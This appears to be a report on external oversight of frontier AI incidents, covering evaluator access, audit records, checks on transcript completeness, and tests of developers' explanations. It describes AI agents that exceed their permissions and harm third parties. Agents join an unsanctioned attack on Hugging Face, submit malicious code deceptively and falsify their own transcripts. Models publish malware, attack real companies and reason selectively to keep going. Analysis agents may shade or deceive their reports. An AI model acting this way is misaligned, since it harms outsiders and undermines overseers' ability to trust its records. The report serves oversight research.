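Agreements often describe access as "deep" or "limited", terms the parties may understand differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Trying to provoke harmful behaviour, or running capture-the-flag tasks |
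| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words | Comparing what the model writes with what its activations suggest |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model indirectly, without copying its parameters | Sending the developer analysis code to run on the full model |
| White-box | Use the whole model, including its parameters | Tracing a behaviour to particular circuits inside the model |

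A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The third level is attractive because the weights would stay with the developer, while an evaluator could still do almost everything that full access allows.

Cyber evaluators do not have to trust what a model writes, because they can see whether it obtained the flag. Tlaie and Farrell's argument that current black-box methods mostly amount to "asking a machine whether it is safe" is therefore too harsh on cyber evaluations. It applies better to questions of motive. If a model writes that it believes its target is simulated, an evaluator without access to the internals can edit the evidence about the target and observe what the model does, but cannot check the statement against the model's activations.

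The four levels cover access to the model but not to records or people. At OpenAI, METR lacked even black-box access to the main model, but it had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and could question the staff. It could learn from these which instructions the agents had received and how they had organised themselves, information that nobody could recover from the weights. An agreement should therefore specify access to models, records and staff separately.

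Where the evaluator works matters too. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered evaluation on the developer's premises the best format but not yet feasible. A year later, METR's team worked on a developer's premises, though mainly with transcripts rather than model internals.

### What each side wants to keep private

Developers have reasons to resist deep access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a competitor could profit from a model's weights, architecture or training details, and that an attacker could use information about its safeguards to get round them. Some training data also contains personal information that the developer may not be free to share.

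Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly their tests. Suppose an evaluator has written the museum task from the beginning of this report and wants to use it on every new model. It sends the task through the developer's servers, and the developer keeps a copy. If that copy later ends up in training data, the next model may find the flag because it was trained on the old page of opening hours. The developer may have legitimate reasons to look at the task, such as seeing what an outsider is doing with a model that has no safeguards or checking a result it thinks is wrong.

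Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to withhold something that the owner requires. In the museum case, the owner wants to withhold the version of the model without safeguards, which the evaluator requires, and the evaluator wants to withhold the text of the task, which the owner requires.

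The definition helps in negotiations because it directs attention to the overlaps, which the two sides may be able to shrink. For example, an evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one the public will use, because the developer could otherwise swap in another version. But the developer may worry that a precise description of the model would give away technical details. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would show which version was tested and reveal nothing else. They also discuss cryptographic and hardware-based methods that could let each side use the other's material without seeing it.

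Where no such method is available, evaluators have sometimes held back their best tests. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, rather than the fully private one. They found that most existing arrangements for outside evaluation were made with little attention to the evaluator's privacy.

Even when an incident investigation involves no secret test, investigators have notes, suspicions and drafts that they may need to keep from the developer. METR's team wrote part of its first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI then sent the document to the team's own accounts. Much of the analysis also ran on OpenAI's model. METR described OpenAI as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the company took advantage of this arrangement. But investigators who suspected a developer of hiding something would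 need to work where the developer could not see which transcripts they were reading.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics of the OpenAI investigation argued that its terms made it independent in name only. OpenAI had chosen the dates, excluded the most important questions and withheld the main model, and it could redact non-public information from the report. It could also choose not to invite METR again, which gave METR a reason to avoid offending it.

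METR acknowledged this pressure, writing that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. It knew that its report might make developers less willing to call in outsiders, and said that this had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relations had also affected the design of the whole process in an earlier project. METR nevertheless stood by its substantive conclusions about the OpenAI incident and called the investigation an excellent precedent.

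These reasons are better grounds for accepting a narrow scope than for softening the wording of a report. OpenAI took part voluntarily, so if METR had refused the terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's account. But an evaluator could use the same argument to accept almost any terms, so it needs to decide beforehand which ones it would refuse.

METR's findings do not look like those of an investigator under OpenAI's control. METR reported that over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board when the attack took off quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had tried to alert a human. "In name only" is therefore too strong a description of the answers, but it is a fairer description of how the two sides settled the questions, since OpenAI could keep a subject out of the investigation by not agreeing to it.

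### Recording the terms

Readers can judge the OpenAI investigation in this way only because METR published its terms. For evaluations in general, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record with six fields. Applied to the OpenAI investigation, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research |
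| What they evaluate | Seven questions about agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, 2026, with the exclusions listed |
| How they evaluate it | AI agents search the transcripts and messages, and people check selected parts |
| Access and resources | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers and six days on the premises, but no access to the main model |
| Integrity of the process | OpenAI requested the review and paid no fee, but provided free use of its models |
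| Review and communication | OpenAI comments on drafts and may redact non-public information |

The field for what the auditors evaluate can also list conditions that would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model. In an incident investigation, new evidence could also make the findings out of date. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way while METR was working.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, for how fully they gave this information. A report could get from 0 to 2 points in each field. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. METR's three reports in the sample all scored 0 for integrity, and two scored 0 for access. The scores measure only what a report disclosed, so an evaluator with very little access could still get full marks for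 access by describing and justifying that access.

Besides filling in the six fields, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. METR's report covers its limitations well but justifies its scope less fully. It gives OpenAI's reasons for the two dates but doesn't explain why the causes in training were left out.

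## Checking that the record is complete, unaltered and correctly read

An evaluator with permission to read transcripts still depends on whoever collected them. The developer may have left some out, by mistake or on purpose, and the agents may have damaged others. If there are too many to read, the evaluator also has to trust an AI model's account of what they contain. METR faced all these problems at OpenAI, and Anthropic faced several when it searched its own records.

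### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI picked the roughly 285 transcripts that METR used on its first two visits by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents exploited. This was a reasonable way to find attackers quickly, but an outsider cannot tell from the search terms how many transcripts matched or which of the matches the developer passed on.

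METR could check whether the set of transcripts was complete because it had a second record, the agents' message board. On its second visit, it drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for their authors among the transcripts. It found three, and OpenAI found six after a more thorough search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced 25 per cent of those to transcripts in the set and estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent, because its search had missed some authors.

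The first two results were based on too little data to support firm conclusions. The 95 per cent interval is 7 to 45 per cent for 3 in 15, and 20 to 64 per cent for 6 in 15. With 300 messages, the interval around OpenAI's figure of 25 per cent is about 20 to 30 per cent, so even after the correction METR had clearly seen less than half of the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 for the address of the main message board and handed over the 1,196 transcripts that matched, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can see that this rule would miss an agent that took part without ever touching that board. With the original set of 285, which overlapped with this one, METR had about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 100 of the original set therefore did not match the new rule, perhaps because they came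 from other dates or because their agents had communicated elsewhere.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

METR then repeated its test on the larger set. It drew 100 random messages from the same week, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the exact action that posted each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
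| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a restart of its software environment had wiped that part of the transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message, but not the moment of sending | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. In its text, METR counts six messages with a known agent and no known action, but the table has seven. One of the three late messages also came from a script, so METR may have entered it twice.

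Agents in the set had written 99 of the 100 messages, and METR concluded that they were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. But the transcripts showed only 93 being posted, so METR estimated that it could see a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. It also estimated by a separate method that restarts had wiped 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity, which is consistent with that figure.

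If METR had found the author of every one of the 100 messages, that result would have put an upper limit of about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, on the share of messages with no author in the set. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing 100 messages without a miss is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 2.95 per cent. For a sample of n messages with no misses, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

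METR had one miss, so the rule doesn't apply. The limit is now the value of p at which the chance of no more than one miss is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7 per cent, so the sample only just supports 95 per cent as a minimum. "Well over 95%" fairly describes the most likely value, 99 per cent. For the exact actions, seven misses give a limit of about 13 per cent, so the set might show as little as 87 per cent of the activity. Both calculations assume that the AI agent matched messages to authors correctly. A false match would make the set look more complete than it was.

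The sample consists of messages, so it also does not show how many agents were involved. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files, and 1 per cent of those is about 600. One organiser could have sent them all, or 120 agents could have posted five times each. An agent that joined the attack without posting could not appear in the sample. Agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software, a figure that METR found plausible but did not examine closely.

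A random sample also cannot include messages that no longer exist. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system the message board ran on, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. METR saw no successful deletion and thought it unlikely that the copy was materially wrong, but could not rule it out. A reviewer could check for deletions by taking posts recorded in the transcripts and looking for them on the board. METR built a database of messages from the transcripts for a different purpose. It contained about 110,000 entries, while the board had just over 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks most of the excess came from failed attempts to post. If so, a reviewer looking for deleted messages would first have to exclude tens of thousands that were never posted.

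### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic had a harder task because it was looking for incidents that nobody had reported. Its July review of 141,006 runs found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its records, and later explained that the agent had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

The mistake lay in the choice of transcripts, so a reviewer could have reread all 141,006 and agreed with every one of Anthropic's findings without discovering it. To catch this kind of error, the reviewer needs a count of all runs from a source that played no part in the search, such as the developer's job-scheduling system or the evaluation vendor's invoices. If the vendor billed for 150 batches of runs and the developer searched 149, the reviewer can ask about the missing batch.

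### What finding four out of four proves

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from training environments and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

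Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before it scanned the transcripts, so they served as a test of whether the scan could find known incidents. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) wrongly presents the scan as the way Anthropic identified them.

Four cases are a very small test of a search's recall, which is the share of real cases it finds. If the search finds or misses each case independently, it finds all four with probability r⁴, where r is its recall. This probability is 5 per cent when r is 0.47, so finding all four is compatible with missing about half of all incidents. The four incidents involved seven runs, and finding seven out of seven would raise the minimum recall from 47 to 65 per cent, but four of those runs attempted the same task and attacked the same target, so they hardly count as separate tests.

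Even the 47 per cent figure is valid only if the known cases did not influence the design of the search. Anthropic's staff knew that all four incidents had occurred in one vendor's environments, and that each time the model had unexpectedly reached the internet. A search designed with those facts in mind would probably find those incidents but might be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's search found no new incidents, which makes it unlikely that many similar ones remained in those transcripts, although one or two could have. If the recall was 47 per cent, the search had a 53 per cent chance of missing a single unknown incident, but only a 4 per cent chance of missing all of them if there were five. This holds only if the unknown incidents were about as easy to find as the known ones.

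An outside reviewer could check a random sample of the transcripts the first stage discarded. A clean sample of 10,000 would show that the stage did not fail on a large scale, but it would provide almost no evidence about rare failures. The first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. By the rule of three, finding nothing wrong in 10,000 of them would limit the rate of bad transcripts to 0.03 per cent, which still allows about 140,000. To show that fewer than 100 remained, the reviewer would need a clean sample of about 14 million.

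Planted cases would be a better test. People who did not build the search could write realistic transcripts of many different incidents and mix them in with the real ones. If the search found all of 59 planted cases, its recall for cases of that kind would be at least 95 per cent, at the same level of confidence. However, the test would not cover kinds of incident that the writers had not thought of.

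### What counts as an incident

The result also depends on what a developer is looking for. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18. The White House said Anthropic had discovered the cases in late September, after publishing the results of its large scan.

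Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents, so they do not contradict its statement that it had found nothing "of similar or worse severity". The statement is consistent with Claude having flagged some of them as minor during the scan, or never having seen them. A reader who remembered it as a claim that Anthropic had found nothing else in the 481 million transcripts it searched would have been surprised in October.

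Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, reports that automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources in evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox tooling. That result does not cover the four incidents, which took place in vendor-built environments where the internet connection was already open. A reviewer should therefore obtain the exact definition behind every negative result and the number of milder cases that the developer set aside.

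### Records that the agents could not reach

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of 96 of its transcripts, or about 7 per cent. This count is a minimum, because the AI classifier that produced it missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways. The cases METR found were all small tests and easy to recognise. It could not exclude subtler ones, but argued that agents capable of falsifying records on a large scale would probably have left some attempts of intermediate size, and it saw none. The argument is sensible, but it works only if METR would have noticed them.

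A log is better evidence if the agent cannot reach the system that writes it. In the museum task, the web server keeps a list of the pages that visitors request, but this list is poor evidence once the model has broken into the server, which is its job. A separate machine that carries the traffic between the two computers could keep its own log. That log would show each request even if the model had taken over the server, though it would not contain the model's reasoning. This logging has to be set up before the run starts, so the developer and the vendor need to plan for it.

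A developer can also make later changes to a transcript detectable. When a run ends, the developer computes a hash of the transcript, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character, and sends it to the evaluator. Months later, the evaluator computes the hash again and compares the two. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer sent the first hash. It does not show that the file was accurate to begin with, so this check would not have caught the false parts of METR's transcripts.

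If there is no protected log, an evaluator can compare records from different sources. For example, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the attackers on July 13, and METR's transcripts were consistent with that.

METR also checked its estimates of when each action took place. It had based them on moments when an agent happened to see the real time, and had filled in the times between. To test the method, it hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the known times tend to cluster, so the hidden one usually had a close neighbour. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions that METR had chosen, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them. The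 sample was small, but METR had not used these times to build its estimates.

Some facts are only in third parties' records. Anthropic corrected two details of its September assessment the day after publishing it. PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, had removed a model's malicious package in less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and another model had gained access to one neighbouring system rather than several. Both corrections made the incidents look slightly less serious. An evaluator with permission to contact PyPI and the system's owner could confirm such details with them.

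### What an attestation can establish

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. An attestation is a developer's formal statement that something the evaluator could not check is true. Because it puts the developer's reputation at stake, it gives some protection against a deliberate lie, but it gives none against an honest mistake. In late July, for example, Anthropic could have attested in good faith, but wrongly, that it had searched every run with internet access.

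Tracing messages reduced how much METR had to take on trust, but OpenAI had supplied both the message board and the transcripts. To hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to remove it from both, and also remove the other agents' replies to it and reasoning about it from transcripts that METR was about to read. This would be difficult to do convincingly for an agent that had written to many others.

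Removing a transcript unnoticed would be much easier in a case like Anthropic's, where each run involved a single model instance working alone, because the other transcripts would contain no trace of the missing one. An evaluator that reviews isolated runs therefore needs scheduling records and vendor invoices more than METR did at OpenAI.

An attestation is more useful if it is specific enough that someone could prove it wrong. "We have provided all relevant transcripts" leaves the developer to decide what is relevant. A better statement would give the search rule, the systems and dates it covered, the number of matches, and the name of the person who ran the search. It should also list where the developer did not look.

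### More text than anyone can read

Even if METR's transcripts had averaged only two million tokens each, the full set would have contained about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65 working years to finish.

An AI model can do this far faster, but its speed depends on the rate limit the developer sets. One pass through the same text would take just over an hour at OpenAI's original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and less than seven minutes at the final one. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the full set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and had further agents follow up the results. It estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. An evaluator paying for its own credits would have to run fewer searches or accept a less reliable answer.

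Evaluators who use ordinary public models can expect cyber classifiers to interfere, as OpenAI's did at first. This is presumably because a transcript of a cyberattack looks much like a request for help with one. Evaluators should ask for an unblocked model before the work begins.

### Mistakes by the AI readers

METR described the AI analysis agents it used to read transcripts as "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

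The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR warned that its anecdotes might therefore be too charitable to the agents or make them look better organised than they were.

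The researchers checked what they could, but the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and short transcript passages were hard to understand out of context. The researchers did not have time to read much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps, so the lack of a reported finding in those areas is very weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

METR believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But such a person could not have read all the transcripts in six days, or even six years, so the practical alternative was to read a few dozen carefully. That would have been enough to understand some individual agents, but not to show that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

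### When the reader is also a suspect

GPT-5.6 Sol was a particularly problematic choice for reading the transcripts because instances of it had taken part in the attack. METR wrote that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents, and that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating might have made them more inclined to do the same. METR noticed no specific lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

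Even an honest model may find an excuse convincing because it would have made the same excuse itself. Anthropic was in a similar position, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and graded many of the company's later experiments. Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning misled one of its monitors about one incident but was the only thing that alerted it to another. A reviewer should therefore have AI readers judge the actions both with and without the reasoning, and look closely at cases where the verdicts differ.

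A second model from another company would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Developers may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers, but they can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. That model may read the transcripts less accurately, but human reviewers could still concentrate on those where the two models disagree.

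### Measuring how well a scanner works

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces the guide by Dubois and colleagues, to which CAISI contributed. CAISI describes the guide's process as preparing the logs, then repeatedly designing and validating a scanner, which is a program that searches transcripts for a particular behaviour.

Some scanners do not need an AI model. One example from Dubois and colleagues searches the outputs for an error message that appears when a command does not exist. Anyone can repeat this search and get the same result. Another example detects refusals, which requires judgement, so a model reads the whole transcript and explains its verdict with references to particular messages. *Transect* similarly links each finding in its summary of a run to its source in the transcript. A person can then check a finding in minutes, but the links do not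 help to identify anything the scanner overlooked.

To find out how much a scanner overlooks, people have to label transcripts without knowing its verdict. An evaluator could do this as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a case, with borderline examples, before looking at any results.
2. Use one group of transcripts to improve the scanner's instructions, and then stop changing them.
3. Run the scanner on the remaining transcripts. Mix the flagged ones with a random sample of the unflagged ones and remove the verdicts.
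4. Have two people label each transcript separately, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Compare the labels with the verdicts.

Suppose an evaluator follows these steps with 10,000 transcripts, looking for runs in which a model attacked a system outside its task. The scanner flags 300 transcripts, and the labellers agree with 240 of those flags. They find 5 real cases in a random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts. That rate of 1 per cent suggests there are about 97 such cases among the 9,700 unflagged transcripts.

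| | Real cases | Not real cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flagged (estimated from the sample) | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |

The scanner's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases, is 240/300, or 80 per cent. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged, is 240/337, or about 71 per cent. Because the estimate of missed cases rests on only five transcripts, the 95 per cent interval for recall runs from about 52 to 85 per cent. A developer could truthfully report that the scanner was right on 98 per cent of transcripts, but that figure is high mainly because real cases are rare, and a scanner that never flagged anything would score almost 97 per cent.

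The labellers should not know the verdicts, because a person who has just read a confident explanation of why a run was harmless is likely to agree with it. They also need to see unflagged transcripts, because checking a scanner's hits measures only its precision. METR mostly checked passages that its analysis agents had flagged, although it also read some random ones. In its search for agents that had thought about alerting a human, only 3 to 6 of the 10 hits were real, a precision of 30 to 60 per cent, but we can't tell from those hits how many such agents the search missed.

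Anthropic could not check all its AI graders' verdicts by hand either, and placed more trust in comparisons than in absolute rates. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which describes a tool for checking whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning, likewise uses the same scanner for every model to keep all the measurements on one scale. If a grader finds half of all cases, it will count 20 of 40 in one group and 10 of 20 in another, so the first group will correctly appear to have twice as many. But if the first group's model writes more persuasive excuses and the grader finds only a quarter of its cases, it will count 10 in each group and the difference will disappear. The evaluator therefore needs enough human labels to estimate the grader's recall for each group separately.

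Even a carefully validated scanner can find a fault in a test only if some run exposed it. Mohl and colleagues note that transcripts can show whether an agent tried every possible answer and whether the scorer let it pass. If no agent tried this, the evaluator has to inspect the scorer directly.

Precision and recall figures apply only to the model, instructions and kind of transcript that the evaluator tested. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* tried three models as the scanner's judge (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and found the choice of judge "consequential". An evaluator that switches to a newer model during an investigation should label a fresh sample, even if the newer model is better at most other things.

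## Testing the developer's explanation of what the model did

Even a complete transcript, read correctly, may not show why the model acted as it did, because the reasons the model wrote down can be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic published one explanation of its incidents in July 2026 and a much less favourable one six weeks later, after running experiments on the same transcripts.

### The four incidents

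All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic had told the models that they could not reach the internet, but a misconfiguration meant that they could. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get its flag by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, and spent most of the run trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software for malware. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the owner's live database. The model did not stop on its own, and the session timed out while it was preparing another package.

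Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was attacking a target machine when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files. Later it recognised a real company's name, labelled the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

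The earliest incident, in January, involved a test version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model had used up its tokens.

### The July and September explanations

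On July 30, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, mainly blaming the test set-up rather than the models' own tendencies. Because the models had been told there was no internet, Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It also took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop.

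Some of the evidence in the same post did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real but continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic added that a human in the model's position would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

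Press coverage could err in the other direction. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported an incident in which, by Anthropic's account, the cage was already open. But the article also quoted a security executive, Kok Tin Gan, whose explanation does not depend on any mistaken belief. He said that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the means should expect it to sometimes meet the goal in ways they did not intend.

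By August 31, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems. In its full assessment of September 9, it named the alignment problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

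The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, because without it the models could not have reached the outside systems. The September assessment instead addresses why the models attacked those systems once they could. It covers three of the incidents in depth and the Opus 4.6 incident only briefly.

### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic relied mainly on reading each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. Mythos 5 usually called its surroundings a simulation. At one point it noticed a sign that it was on the real internet, wrote in its next step that attacking the real PyPI would not be acceptable, and then decided that PyPI was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, the model took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

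Five times, Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. This looks like indifference, although Anthropic pointed out that the model was not considering a harmful action at any of those times. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The research model used about 50,000 tokens on that question and still reached the wrong answer.

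The transcripts alone show that one explanation does not cover all four incidents. Opus 4.7 wrote about a real website with real users. The Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and no passage raised the question of whether it had permission.

It is much harder to tell from the transcript whether a stated belief caused an action. A model that sincerely thought PyPI was simulated could write the same sentences as one looking for an excuse. A doubt that doesn't appear in the transcript may also have influenced what the model did.

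### Judging the same outputs out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each output from the incident on its own. They classified 79 per cent of the outputs as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and had not addressed the question in the remaining 27 per cent. Three of the run's 1,881 actions would be under 0.2 per cent, so the 1 per cent figure must refer to a subset of perhaps 270.

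The research model showed a smaller gap. While it was testing the internet, it treated 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign of a real system, whereas a separate instance put the share at 66 per cent.

These comparisons show that the context changed how the models read the evidence, but context can also give a model good reason to read evidence differently. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet. Suppose a model is therefore 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees an output that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the internet is real rises from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent, so the model could reasonably treat that output as part of the simulation. But five independent outputs of this kind would raise the probability to 91 per cent.

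The outputs in the incident were not independent of one another, since a sufficiently elaborate simulation could have produced them all. Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation. Still, the false prompt makes the model's confidence more excusable at the start than it was more than a thousand actions later.

The two conditions also differed because the separate instances had to answer the question, whereas the original model did not have to address it. The gap between 1 and 79 per cent is therefore probably larger than the difference in judgement.

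### Asking the model

Anthropic cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a follow-up question from a human and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

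The model acknowledged the risk most often around the time it chose the plan, and less often as evidence accumulated that it was on the real internet. The rate jumped back to about 40 per cent after the software replaced much of the long transcript with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the model's own earlier text had been keeping its answers from changing.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model withholds such concerns from people. But a promise of privacy may also imply that an admission is expected.

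When Mythos 5 wrote that there was some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model retracted the statement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent, although the question contained no new evidence about the target.

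In 75 per cent of its first answers, Opus 4.7 said that it was authorised to attack the company. When Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. This may show that the model could have worked this out earlier if it had tried, or it may have agreed because pointed questions tend to produce agreement. The answers alone cannot settle which.

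The research model's answers did not reliably predict its behaviour. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times but continued with the task in 210 of those cases, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans.

### A resampling test, step by step

Resampling avoids the problem of self-reports, because it measures what the model does when someone changes the evidence. Anthropic's main test of Mythos 5 compared two explanations. If the model attacked because it thought PyPI was simulated, evidence that PyPI was real should have deterred it. If it was reckless, it would have gone ahead even when it thought PyPI might be real. The test worked roughly as follows:

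1. Choose a point just before the decision. One of the points Anthropic used was action 67, where the model was about to commit itself to the malicious package.
2. Make three versions of the transcript up to that point: one unchanged, one with added signs that the system is real, such as genuine security certificates, and one with added signs that it is fake.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts for each version.
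4. Restart the model from each version many times and let it run for five turns. Another Claude model makes up the outputs that the tools would have returned.
5. Check that the edit changed what the model wrote about its surroundings. If it did not, the test shows nothing.
6. Compare how often the model acted outside its sandbox.

The edit passed the check at step 5. In about 11 per cent of replays with the unchanged transcript, the model wrote that its target might be real. With the added signs, it did so in 88 per cent. Anthropic then tried a blunter edit, a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica.

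| Edit | Prediction if the model was only mistaken | Prediction if it was reckless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks often | Attacks often | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays |
| Signs that the system is real | Attacks much less | Attacks about as often | About 45% |
| Signs that the system is fake | Attacks at least as often | Attacks about as often | About 45% |
| Outright statement that it is real | Stops | Depends on how reckless it is | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |

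The model was willing to act after writing that the target might be real, but not after an unambiguous statement that the target was real. This counts against the July explanation, because an agent that sees a serious chance of harming strangers should stop before it is certain. It also counts against the idea that the model did not care at all whether its victims were real.

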